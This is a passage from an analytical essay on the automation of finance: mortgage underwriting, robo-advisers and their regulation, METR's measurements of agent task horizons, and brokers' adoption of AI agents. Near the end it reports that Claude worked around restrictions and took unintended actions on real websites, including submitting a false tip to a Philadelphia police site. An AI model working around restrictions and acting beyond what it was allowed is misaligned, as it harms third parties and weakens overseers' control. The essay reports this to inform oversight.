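Johnson and Tzur-Ilan argue that it did. They compared nine lenders that started with Loan Prospector, which used new statistical rules, with 17 that started with Desktop Underwriter, which still applied the old ones. Both groups automated at the same time, so a difference between them should come from the rules. The lenders had mostly chosen the program owned by the company they already sold loans to, which makes it less likely that reckless lenders picked the looser one.

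Before the change, about 22% of loans were more than 2.5 times the borrower's yearly income. Among the Loan Prospector lenders, that share rose by about 2 percentage points relative to the others. House prices also rose faster where those lenders did more business, and were 1.8% higher by 1996 for every extra 4.4 percentage points of market share the lenders had held in 1993. There was no such effect for similar lenders that had adopted neither program, or for early users of Desktop Underwriter. The new rules therefore raised prices, and automation mattered because lenders applied those rules through the software.

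The evidence for a national effect is much weaker than the evidence from these towns. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan calculate that the spread of the programs could account for a 16% rise in house prices from 1993 to 2005. This assumes that later adopters had the same effect as the first few, and that lenders nationwide could find the extra money without interest rates rising. Even if both assumptions hold, most of the rise remains unexplained, because national house prices roughly doubled over that period. In an earlier version of the study, *Automated Underwriting and Housing Market Dynamics*, they argued that the programs could explain a large share of the boom's price growth. In the May 2026 revision, they claim only that the programs may have played a role in the boom's early stages.

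Foote and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion with a different test. They reason that if lenders relax their limits on debt relative to income, people with low current incomes should increase their borrowing most, and the gap between large and small mortgages should narrow. They used lenders' reports and a national housing survey to measure how mortgage size varied with income each year. The gap did narrow in the 1990s, when the programs were spreading. During the boom of the 2000s, mortgages grew at about the same rate for rich and poor borrowers. Foote and colleagues infer that people at all income levels were borrowing more because they expected house prices to keep rising.

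Johnson and Tzur-Ilan object that the early Loan Prospector lenders increased large loans at every income level, so the income test could miss the programs' effect. They also think Foote and colleagues assumed that lenders adopted the programs at once, although usage grew most from 1998 to 2000. Both are fair points, but if the new rules helped all income groups equally, something else must have narrowed the gap in the 1990s.

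The programs' role in the later crash is even harder to establish. According to the Credit Slips post, people still typically underwrote the riskier subprime loans by hand in 2006. The post also warned that an "accept" was worthless if the loan officer had entered a false income, and that mortgage fraud was rising. The new rules probably raised house prices modestly in the 1990s, while the larger boom that followed needed other causes.

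House prices in pairs of counties moved more closely together after different lenders in them adopted Loan Prospector. On average, a typical increase in shared use raised the correlation by only about one percentage point. The result still matters for supervisors, whichever side is right, because when separate lenders rely on one program, a mistake in its rules reaches all of them at once.

### Harm that builds up slowly

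A faulty lending program could run for years unnoticed. Knight Capital's faulty trading program, by contrast, lost about $170,000 a second, and anyone watching the affected shares could see that something was wrong. If a lending program approves too many weak loans, the defaults arrive gradually. Freddie Mac needed three years of repayments to learn that its underwriters were little better than chance. If the program wrongly refuses people, each of them receives a letter with a plausible reason and cannot compare it with anyone else's.

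Small biases are hard to detect in small samples. Suppose a lender refuses 10% of its white applicants and 11.5% of equally qualified Black applicants. An analyst would need about 3,400 applications from each group before that gap reached twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out chance. Many lenders never receive that many applications. Yet across a million Black applicants, the same bias would mean 15,000 wrongful refusals.

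The automatic controls that work in trading are therefore little use here, because a computer cannot measure unfairness immediately. A kill switch would also stop the program's good decisions, leaving every applicant to wait for a person. Supervisors of lending have much more time to react than supervisors of trading, but the extra time helps only if they collect the right records and examine enough of them together. It also helps less as the volume of loans grows. If a regulator received a report every quarter, Upstart would make about 375,000 loans between reports at its 2025 pace.

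## Robo-advice: its spread and its supervision

Robo-advisers avoided both of the obstacles that held back electronic exchanges for decades. An investor can move an account to one without waiting for other investors to do the same, and American law allowed these services from the start. In 2015 the consultancy A.T. Kearney forecast that robo-advisers would manage $2.2 trillion for Americans by 2020. At the end of 2020, the four best-known services managed roughly $300 billion, most of it in a service that also employed human advisers.

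### What the program does with a client's money

Suppose a 35-year-old has $40,000 to invest for retirement. The robo-adviser's questionnaire asks about income, savings, when the client will need the money, and what the client would do if the portfolio lost a fifth of its value. The program turns the answers into two scores out of 10. This client has a steady job and 30 years to wait, so scores 8 for ability to bear losses, but admits to being likely to sell in a crash, so scores only 4 for willingness. The program averages the two to get 6 and looks up the matching portfolio in a table. With invented figures:

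| Risk score | Shares | Bonds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 70% |
| 4 | 45% | 55% |
| 6 | 60% | 40% |
| 8 | 75% | 25% |
| 10 | 90% | 10% |

The program buys $24,000 of share funds and $16,000 of bond funds. It then checks the account every day, but trades only if the portion in shares is more than five percentage points from its 60% target. If shares rise by 20% and bonds don't change, shares make up 64.3% of the account and the program doesn't trade. If shares rise by 25%, the portion is 65.2%, and the program sells $2,400 of shares to get back to 60%.

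Many services also sell investments at a loss to reduce the client's tax bill. Say a share fund that cost $10,000 has dropped to $8,000. The program sells it and puts the $8,000 into a similar fund, so the client stays invested. Setting the $2,000 loss against a gain made elsewhere saves the client $300 this year at a 15% tax rate. Part of this tax is only postponed, because the new fund cost less and will show a larger taxable gain when the client sells it. American tax law disallows the loss if the client buys the same fund, or a substantially identical one, within 30 days before or after the sale. An automatic monthly purchase of the old fund can cause such a "wash sale".

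The client approves none of these trades. Wealthfront, one of the first robo-advisers, describes its main service as "fully discretionary, automated, passive" and accepts accounts from $500. On the scale Mills used, the client is an observer, but the program, like a matching engine, has almost no freedom. Anyone with the table, the five-point threshold and a list of prices could predict every purchase and sale. The people who wrote the rules made the important decisions. If they had used the lower of the two scores instead of the average, this client would have had $6,000 less in shares.

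### Counting the money

Automated advice is older than its nickname. In 2021 SEC examiners dated it back more than two decades, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Finds Widespread Deficiencies Among Robo-Advisors* (2021). The independent firms that made it popular came later. Wealthfront started in 2008 under the name kaChing and launched its automated service in 2011, according to IPOX, a research firm that follows new share listings and ranks Wealthfront second among independent American robo-advisers, after Betterment. (Renaissance Capital, a similar firm, gives the founding year as 2007.)

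Wealthfront is now listed and publishes its figures every month. The 2018 figure below comes from an SEC case and predates the company's cash accounts. The others come from Wealthfront (2026) and the company's later report for June.

| Date | Investment advisory assets | Cash accounts | Clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | Over $11 billion | None | – |
| April 2025 | $37.1 billion | $43.8 billion | 1.26 million |
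| April 2026 | $51.7 billion | $44.9 billion | 1.46 million |
| June 2026 | $54.3 billion | $44.8 billion | 1.49 million |

Lambe (2026) reported in *Wealthfront Adds $532 Million in September Net Deposits* that Wealthfront's client assets had reached $101 billion by September 2026. Nearly half of that was in cash accounts, which work much like savings accounts, and not under automated advice. Wealthfront classes all other client assets as advisory, but that figure probably also overstates the money under automated advice, because clients can pick their own shares.

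Rising markets also inflate the growth rate. Advisory assets grew by $14.6 billion, or 39%, in the year to April 2026, but clients added only about $1 billion of new money in the last three months of that period. At that rate, deposits would account for about $4 billion of the year's increase and higher prices for the rest. The number of clients grew by 15%, which is a better guide to uptake, although it includes people who hold only cash.

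### Forecasts of trillions

A.T. Kearney expected the $2.2 trillion it forecast to be 5.6% of Americans' invested money, which implies a total of about $39 trillion. At the end of 2020, Vanguard's personal advice service had about $200 billion, Schwab's had about $60 billion, and Betterment and Wealthfront each had more than $20 billion. Together they held about 0.8% of that $39 trillion. Vanguard's service combined software with human advisers, so the money these firms managed entirely by software was less than 0.3% of the total.

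Business Insider's research arm was even further off with its 2016 forecast of $8 trillion worldwide by 2020. SEC staff cited its report the next year when they called robo-advisers a fast-growing trend. Robo-advice was growing fast but, as with hybrid corn, early growth was little help in predicting where uptake would level off.

Robo-advisers have grown since 2020 but still have far less than a tenth of the market. To reach 10% of even that old $39 trillion total, they would need $3.9 trillion, which is 72 times what Wealthfront had in advisory accounts in June 2026.

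### Why most investors stayed away

Winning a customer costs a lot compared with what the customer pays. Wealthfront's advisory revenue is about 0.2% of advisory assets a year, or $40 on a $20,000 account. The company spent $11.2 million on marketing in the three months to April 2026, about $230 for each net new client, which a $20,000 account would take almost six years to pay back. This somewhat overstates the cost, because the company also has to replace clients who leave, and some new clients bring more profitable business. Cash accounts, a business similar to banking, produced 70% of its revenue that quarter with 46% of the assets.

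Wealthfront still made a profit, so the business model can work on a modest scale. Investors have become less optimistic about the company, though. The midpoint of its proposed IPO price range would have valued it at $2.4 billion, according to Renaissance Capital. In early 2026 Wealthfront bought back shares at an average price of $8.66, which implies a value of about $1.5 billion.

Large firms with established brands also struggled, so obscurity can't fully explain the slow uptake. UBS closed its British robo-adviser in 2018, and Investec closed its own in 2019. In the United States, JPMorgan Chase shut its automated service in 2024, the same year Goldman Sachs handed its robo-advice accounts to Betterment.

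Many people with substantial savings seem to want a person to talk to, especially when markets fall. Vanguard offered them one for about 0.3% a year and could advertise to the millions of investors who already held its funds, so it avoided most of the marketing costs that an independent firm faces. Edward Jones, a brokerage with a large network of branch offices, launched its own combination of software and advisers only in 2026. *Why Edward Jones is finally chasing next-gen investors with a hybrid robo* (Shaw, 2026) notes that Fidelity and Vanguard were already in this market and that Edward Jones was relying on its branch advisers as its main strength. At least for the firms that have done best with robo-advice, the software has become a tool that makes human advisers cheaper.

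### Who used a program, and whether it helped

Francesco D'Acunto, Nagpurnanand Prabhala and Alberto Rossi studied the clients of a large Indian brokerage in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising* (2019). The brokerage offered them a program that analyzed the shares they owned and recommended trades to improve the mix. Clients chose whether to approve the trades, so they kept more control than clients of an American robo-adviser usually do.

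The people who adopted the program were much like other clients in age and similar characteristics, but they had more money in their accounts, traded more and had been getting better returns for the risk they took. But the program most helped clients who had owned fewer than five shares. Their portfolios became more diversified, fluctuated less in value and performed better. Clients who had owned more than ten shares saw little change in diversification. They traded more after adopting it, and their average performance did not improve.

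Among adopters of all kinds, the program reduced but did not eliminate common mistakes, such as selling shares that have gone up while keeping those that have gone down. Clients chose whether to use it, so some may already have been planning to change their habits. The results could well be different for fully automated accounts. Uptake may be a poor measure of benefit, because the keenest users were active investors but the biggest gains went to people who owned only a few shares.

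### An old duty applied to new programs

The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 treats an adviser as a fiduciary, who must act in the client's best interests, give suitable advice and disclose conflicts of interest. Robo-advisers typically register under the same Act, so they had these duties from their first day. Supervisors had no gap in the law to close, unlike the SEC with Instinet. Their other work took longer:

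| Step | Date | Years after Wealthfront's 2011 launch |
|---|---|---|
| Fiduciary duty | 1940 | Already in force |
| SEC staff guidance | February 2017 | 6 |
| First SEC penalties | December 2018 | 7 |
| Published examination findings | November 2021 | 10 |
| Schwab settlement | June 2022 | 11 |

In April 2016 the Massachusetts securities regulator suggested that a fully automated adviser might be inherently unable to fulfil a fiduciary's duty, because it did not investigate each client's circumstances the way a person could. That October the law firm Morgan Lewis, which advises financial companies, argued that an automated adviser could fulfil the duty. The SEC's staff agreed with the industry that this was possible in principle, but took the regulator's concern seriously.

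SEC (2017) announced the staff's guidance on 23 February 2017. Morgan Lewis' *Investment Adviser Perspectives* (2017) reprints the text, which focuses on what a firm tells clients, how it learns about them and how it checks its own program. The staff had found questionnaires that asked for little more than age, income and goals. Some gave clients no room to explain an answer, and no employee was available to ask about contradictions. If someone says they can't afford any loss and then picks the riskiest portfolio, a human adviser would ask why. The staff suggested that a program could warn the client or flag the answers for an employee to review.

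They also suggested that firms test their code before using it and regularly afterwards, tell clients about changes that could materially affect their portfolios, and explain when staff might override the program, for example by halting trades in a market panic. None of this required firms to hand over source code, a demand that had caused trouble for the CFTC. But these were suggestions for meeting an existing duty, so a firm could ignore the details until examiners inspected it.

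### The first cases

The SEC (2018) brought its first two cases against robo-advisers on 21 December 2018. In one, Wealthfront had told clients it would monitor their accounts for trades that might cause wash sales, but it did not. Over more than three years, wash sales occurred in at least 31% of the accounts that used its tax-loss service. That figure counts an account with one small wash sale the same as an account with dozens, so it does not measure how much of the tax benefit clients lost. It shows that the failure was widespread, and a routine test of the program against the company's promise could have revealed it.

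The second case involved little automation. Hedgeable, a firm managing about $81 million, had published comparisons of its performance with that of two competitors. It included less than 4% of its client accounts, and those had earned higher returns than average. Any adviser could have made the same selection by hand.

Hedgeable agreed to pay $80,000 and Wealthfront $250,000, both without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. At Wealthfront's current fee rate, a firm managing $11 billion earns $250,000 in about four days. Hedgeable had closed its service to the public months before the SEC announced the case.

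### What examiners found

By September 2017 the SEC's examiners were sending robo-advisers requests for information as part of a special initiative on electronic advice. They published their findings in November 2021, more than four years later. Nearly all the firms they examined received a deficiency letter, which lists problems to correct but is not a penalty. Ordinary advisers often get one too, so the proportion is less damning than it looks.

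Many firms had no procedures for checking whether their algorithms worked as intended or whether rebalancing took place as they had told clients, according to CSS's *SEC Staff Issues Risk Alert on Robo-Advisers*. CSS sells compliance software, so it has a reason to emphasise such failings, but they match the SEC's complaint about Wealthfront. InvestmentNews' *SEC warns of widespread issues with robo-advice* (2021) reported that risk questionnaires were another major concern. The SEC's staff had raised both code testing and questionnaires in its 2017 guidance, so firms had had more than four years to follow advice that should not have been difficult.

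British supervisors found similar problems. In May 2018 the FCA published two reviews, covering seven firms that managed portfolios online and three that gave automated advice. Some firms did not explain their services and fees clearly, or did not collect enough information about clients' knowledge, goals and ability to bear losses. The FCA told them that automated services had to meet the same standards as human ones. The American and British supervisors worked under different laws, so their similar findings suggest that firms' weak checking was not just a result of American rules.

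The SEC examined roughly 15% of its registered advisers a year in this period. If it had picked them at random, 44% would have gone five years without an examination. But it chooses firms partly by risk and singled out robo-advisers for attention, so they were presumably more likely to be examined. Across the industry, a written duty applies to all advisers at once, while the SEC examines only a fraction of them each year. Between examinations, supervision has to rely on firms' own compliance staff, and examiners found their checks inadequate.

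### Schwab's cash

In the largest case, Schwab's robo-adviser worked as the company intended. From March 2015 to November 2018, Schwab advertised it as having no advisory or hidden fees. The portfolios held between 6% and 29.4% of clients' money in cash, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC hits Schwab robo-adviser with $187 million fine* (2022). Schwab moved the cash to its own bank, lent it out and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients.

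If the bank earns two percentage points more on clients' cash than it pays them, a $40,000 account with 10% in cash would give it $80 a year. That is 0.2% of the account, about what Wealthfront earns from an openly stated fee. Schwab told clients that it used a disciplined method to set the amount of cash and was seeking the best returns. But according to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), Schwab's own analysis showed that the cash would lower clients' returns in most market conditions without reducing their risk. The SEC's head of enforcement said the allocation depended on "how much money the company wanted to make".

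Schwab's subsidiaries agreed to pay a $135 million penalty and about $52 million in surrendered profit and interest, again without admitting or denying the findings. The $187 million total was 748 times what Wealthfront had paid, and large enough for other firms to notice. But the settlement came more than seven years after the misleading statements began.

The fault at Schwab was in a number that people had chosen and in their account of why they chose it, so testing the code would not have exposed it. An examiner had to compare the company's internal analysis with its advertising to find it. The SEC credited its examiners with contributing to the investigation, which is fairly good evidence that inspections beyond the software are useful.

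### A stricter rule, proposed and withdrawn

Schwab broke the law by misleading its clients. If it had clearly disclosed how it made money from the cash, the case would have been much weaker, even though the conflict of interest would have remained. On 26 July 2023 the SEC proposed rules under which disclosure would not have been enough. Brokers and advisers that used predictive analytics, artificial intelligence or similar technology when dealing with investors would have had to eliminate the resulting conflicts of interest or neutralise their effect. According to Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules* (2025), the aim was to stop firms from using such technology to influence investors' behaviour in ways that benefited the firm and harmed the investors.

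The legal blog freewritings.law (2025) called the proposal "extremely controversial". Opponents complained that its definition of technology was broad enough to cover an ordinary spreadsheet. That objection was reasonable, but a narrower definition would have answered it. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025 along with 13 others. It would have to issue a new proposal if it wanted such a rule, according to the SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025).

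The general duties set in 1940 were probably legally sufficient for the robo-advisers of the 2010s. The SEC used them to punish a broken promise, a dishonest advertisement and a hidden conflict of interest without writing new rules. They were less effective at getting firms to check their programs in advance. The withdrawn rule would have mattered more for software that learns what makes each customer trade, because full disclosure does little to protect someone whose weaknesses a program has already worked out.

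### A long delay in a small market

Counting from 2011, supervisors took six years to publish guidance on robo-advice and ten to report what examiners had found. If the count starts when robo-advice reaches 10% of the market, there is no lag, because uptake has never come close to that level. A delay does more damage the more activity it covers, so one can multiply its length by the average uptake during it. If robo-advisers held about 1% of Americans' invested money throughout the seven years before the Schwab settlement, that delay was equivalent to 0.07 years covering the whole market.

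If supervisors had been seven years late in a market that started 10% automated and then automated as fast as trading in NYSE-listed shares did after 2006, average uptake over those years would have been about 66%. That would be equivalent to a 4.6-year delay across the whole market, more than sixty times the figure for robo-advice. Supervisors of robo-advice were not especially quick, but slow uptake gave them time to examine firms, find the common faults and bring cases while most people's savings were elsewhere. They could not have counted on slow uptake in 2015, when forecasters expected robo-advice to manage trillions of dollars within five years. Slow uptake also did little to help Schwab's clients, whose accounts were automated from the day they signed up.

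## How fast AI agents are gaining autonomy in finance

A robo-adviser trades without asking its client, but it follows rules that leave it almost nothing to decide. An AI agent can decide far more, and the length of the software tasks agents can finish has recently been doubling about every four months. About half of financial firms report using agents, mostly for research and other work in which a person still makes the decision. There is a good series of measurements for the growth in agents' ability, but estimates of how fast they are spreading through finance, or gaining the power to act there, are still largely guesses.

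### The length of task an agent can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, produces the most widely quoted measure of agents' ability, the 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure, which is how long people typically need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing.

METR starts by timing people. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and generally gives them the same instructions as the AI. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a task's length is usually the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. An agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious successes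 for cheating. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve. If *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's time horizon and *b* is a constant:

ln(odds of success) = *b* × ln(*h* ÷ *t*)

When *t* equals *h*, the right-hand side is zero and the agent is as likely to succeed as to fail. Suppose a model has a horizon of 10 hours and *b* is 0.9, an invented value. The curve then gives these limits:

| Success rate required | Longest task, in human time |
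|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours |
| 80% | About 2 hours |
| 90% | About 52 minutes |
| 99% | Under 4 minutes |

No bank would let an agent send payments if half of them went wrong, so the lower rows matter more in finance. The last row is the least certain. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, including very short ones. Its 80% horizons have grown at about the same pace as its 50% horizons, and it expects the same at higher success rates.

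A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, not to how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. Completing many short tasks does not lengthen the horizon. An agent that solves a thousand separate one-hour problems has still done only one-hour tasks, although a supervisor would have a thousand results to check.

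Agents' success also varies widely between tasks that take people a similar time. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on around a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and failed every time on another third. A firm that tests an agent on one job therefore learns less than it might expect about how the agent will do on another, even if both jobs take a person the same time.

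### Seven months, then four

METR (2026) recalculated the trend in January with a larger set of tasks and found that horizons had doubled every 196 days on average since 2019, and every 131 days since 2023. The tasks that models can finish become 3.6 times as long each year at the first rate and 6.9 times as long at the second. The older set of tasks had given a doubling time of 165 days since 2023, so some of the apparent speed-up came from changing the test.

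Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told a conference in June that the doubling time was about seven months in 2019 and about four in 2024. The seven-month figure in *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026) comes from METR's first paper, where it is an average over several years that includes some of the later, faster growth. The doubling time in 2019 was probably longer than seven months, which would make the acceleration larger than Breeden suggested.

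The newest measurements are much less precise than the older ones:

| Model | METR's result published | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a work week | – |

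The first two rows come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), the third from *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* (The Decoder), and the last from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Faisal also gives the latest doubling time as 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year. If a work week is 40 hours, the table covers three doublings in eleven months, or one every 3.7 months. This check is rough because METR changed its tasks again during that period.

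Even people who follow the trend closely have underestimated it. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, expected the longest horizon at the end of the year to be about 24 hours and gave a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours. By March, Cotra considered this forecast much too low.

The intervals are wide because METR has few tasks that are hard enough. Its older task set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) therefore added longer tasks for the November update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They warn in its full title that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

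The growth rate is more certain than any single time horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the calculation in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. The doubling time could also be wrong if the people METR hired for its harder tasks were better at their jobs, but testing that would require data METR has not released.

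Each doubling in the length of tasks AI can complete may not reflect the same gain in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks lasting 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If anything, this makes recent progress more impressive, because the latest models have made their gains on longer tasks, where the same proportional increase is harder to achieve.

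### Software tests and financial work

METR's tasks are mostly well-specified software problems that a computer can grade, and few jobs in finance are like that. A financial adviser's client may be unsure what they want, and it can take twenty years to find out whether the advice was good.

For the November update, METR tested models on some work of this kind. It asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model by rewarding correct answers where a program can check them, as in coding and mathematics, but this is harder where success is slow to appear or difficult to define.

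Other evidence supports this. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong) reports that the research organisation Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the METR-style estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated the METR-style horizons from a different index of model ability, so the exact multiples are doubtful, but the conversion alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. METR itself has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks.

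If agents improve fastest at work that is easy to check, trade execution should suit them better than financial advice. A computer can compare an order's cost with the market's average price by the end of the day. Errors also do damage fastest in trading, so agents' weakness at judgement should not reassure supervisors much.

### Half of firms, and few customers

In a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research group, 52% of finance firms were using agentic AI, close to Mills's figure for firms piloting or deploying agents. Both figures count a firm even if agents handle very little of its work.

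Firms also disagree about what an agent is. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, advise caution about claims of adoption because the term has no clear definition. Graham (2026), in *Agents are invading. Will it stick?*, observes that agentic features are becoming common in capital-markets firms' workflow software. A firm could therefore start reporting in surveys that it uses agents because a supplier updated a product, without any change in who makes the firm's decisions.

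Counting individual uses of AI instead of firms gives a very different result. In a 2024 Bank of England and FCA survey of about 120 firms, some 55% of AI uses involved a degree of automated decision-making, but only 2% made decisions fully autonomously. That 2% would fall at the observer end of the spectrum of human roles. The survey is the closest thing to a direct measure of autonomy in finance, but it gives every use equal weight, so a fraud filter that screens every payment counts as much as a tool that two people open once a month. It also mostly predates agents, so the fully autonomous share may be higher now.

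Firms' internal controls appear to lag behind their use of agents. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, report that 88% of the finance professionals they polled had no working governance framework for agentic AI. They ran the poll on LinkedIn and anyone could choose to answer, so the 88% may be far from the industry's true figure. They also use a better source, filings with the SEC. Of 75 large American money managers that disclosed AI use in these filings, 24 (32%) reported a formal policy for governing it, though some of the others may have a policy they did not mention.

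In the FCA's survey of over 5,000 people, 20% said they were likely to use AI that acts within goals they set. Mills describes one in five British adults as already open to AI "making decisions for them", which sounds like a bigger step. Mills also found that demand was strongest where choices feel complex or high-stakes, particularly debt advice, pensions and investments, so people are interested in delegating more than small chores such as moving spare cash to the savings account with the best rate.

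People's stated intentions are a poor forecast of their behaviour, as the predictions about robo-advice showed. The first figures from a broker are much lower. Robinhood, an American share-trading app, introduced accounts for AI agents in July 2026. *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent* (Adoni, 2026) reports that within a month at least 50,000 of the app's roughly 14 million active users had shown interest. That is about 0.4%, and not everyone who shows interest will let an agent trade.

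One early reading can't establish a growth rate. If 0.36% of customers had adopted agents and the rest eventually followed on a logistic curve, 10% would be using them in about three and a half years at the pace that order matching in NYSE-listed shares moved to computers after 2006. At that market's earlier pace, it would take 31 years. The available figures don't show which pace is more likely.

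### Who still decides

Brokers began connecting their platforms to customers' AI agents in early 2026. The customer installs a plug-in that lets a general-purpose model such as Claude, Gemini or ChatGPT read the account and place orders. ThinkMarkets released one in June, and Adoni lists Robinhood, IG Group and eToro among the brokers that now offer them. Many smaller brokers rent trading platforms from MetaQuotes and Spotware, which have their own versions, so a small broker can offer agent trading without building much. Of ten major brokers and platforms with such connections, nine allow Claude.

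An agent's autonomy depends largely on the customer's settings. Robinhood's customers can limit the money the agent can access, watch what it does and disconnect it immediately. They can also choose to approve every credit-card purchase. For trades, Robinhood says agents will preview orders "when appropriate", so an agent may make some trades that the customer hasn't seen in advance. A customer acts as an approver when they approve each order, and as an observer when they set a spending limit and check the account in the evening. Robinhood holds the customer solely responsible for what the agent does in either case.

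Most customers do not seem to have gone that far. ThinkMarkets' chief executive told Adoni that people mainly use its connection for analysis and research, although the volume of trades it generates has risen. Breeden said that in payments, too, consumers and merchants have mostly used agents to recommend purchases while a person completes the transaction, but technology and payment companies are working to automate that last step.

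Trading firms have been equally cautious. Breeden, drawing on a review by an industry standards body, said they use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk operational tasks such as research. In November 2026, traders told Risk.net that agents doing their jobs were a long way off, citing the danger of rogue agents and the value of human relationships (St. Clair, 2026, *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts*). Traders have an obvious interest in believing this. Members of the New York Stock Exchange once made similar arguments for floor trading, and they were partly right about its benefits, but those benefits did not save it.

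Some evidence supports the traders. In recent public contests, leading models traded shares, cryptocurrencies and other assets with real money, and most lost money. They traded too often and made very different decisions when given the same instructions. Losses might be bad luck, but a program that gives a different answer each time is hard for any firm to approve, because a successful test does not show what it will do next.

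The table places these uses on Mills's spectrum. Only the last row, which is not about finance, includes a figure for how often people give up approval.

| Use of agents | Usual human role | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Research at trading firms | Operator or collaborator | An industry review, cited by Breeden |
| Research by brokers' customers | Operator or collaborator | One broker's description |
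| Shopping and payments | Consultant: the AI recommends and the person decides | Breeden's description |
| Trades through a customer's agent | Approver or observer, depending on settings | No published shares |
| Programming with Claude Code | Approver, but observer in 20% to over 40% of sessions | Anthropic's usage records |

The figures in the last row come from a February 2026 study by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. New users of Claude Code, its programming agent, let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions. Experienced users did so in more than 40%, but they also interrupted the agent more often, so many had probably moved from checking every action to watching and stepping in. Part of the difference may exist because people who distrust the agent stop using it before becoming experienced.

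If brokerage customers behave the same way, autonomy could rise quickly without any new product or change in the number of users, because a customer would only have to turn off a setting. Investors may stay more careful than programmers, who can usually undo an agent's mistake by restoring the previous version of a file, because a trade cannot be taken back. That is a guess until brokers publish how many customers approve each order.

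### Errors that take months to surface

People who stop approving each action rely on noticing mistakes afterwards, which can take a long time even at a company with strong reasons to look for them. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, during the company's tests and internal use. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

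In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. According to *Fortune*, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The error may have gone unnoticed for less than two months, since that period includes the time Anthropic took to tell the police. By contrast, Knight Capital's staff knew within minutes that something was wrong with their orders, because the company was losing money so quickly. A false tip is harder to notice because it costs the sender nothing and looks like any other tip.

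One case cannot show how long agents' errors usually go unnoticed, but the contrast with Knight suggests that it depends heavily on what the program was doing. A customer whose agent buys the wrong shares can see them in the account that evening. Robinhood says its support staff can compare the customer's request with what the agent did, which should settle many disputes quickly once someone complains.

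Errors in an agent's research are much harder to detect. Suppose an agent misreads a company's debts as $40 million instead of $400 million, and an analyst uses the number to recommend the shares. A person approves the purchase, and every order complies with the firm's limits. If the shares fall a year later, the firm will probably blame the market. Surveys would record this as a low-risk use with a human in charge, but the error could go unnoticed for longer than one made by an agent with permission to trade.

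## Whether the comparison with AI agents holds

Supervisors of trading programs never had to look for a wrong number in a research note. AI agents differ from the older programs in many such ways, and anyone who treats the automation of finance as a warning about agents has to show that the differences don't spoil the comparison. Set out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. In finance, autonomy rose faster than supervisory capacity.
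2. The gap between them caused harm.
3. AI agents are like the financial programs in the respects that matter.
4. Agents' autonomy is rising faster than that of the financial programs did.
5. So overseers must start on agents sooner, and build faster, than financial supervisors did.

The four financial cases turned out very differently:

| Case | Time to majority use | What the program decides | Supervisory lag | Harm |
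|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic trading (NYSE-listed shares) | About 38 years from 1969 | Almost nothing: it applies the exchange's rules | About 22 years for a binding rule on exchanges' computers, 31 for linked records | Order systems overloaded in the 1987 crash |
| Algorithmic execution and high-frequency trading | No clear start; about half of US share trading by 2009 | Size, timing and price of orders, within limits | At least 4 years in the EU, 5 in US futures | A part in the 2010 crash; Knight Capital's loss of over $460 million |
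| Automated underwriting | About 5 years from 1995 | Can approve a loan but leaves refusals to people | None for the main law, about 21 years for records | Modestly higher house prices; possibly some unfair refusals |
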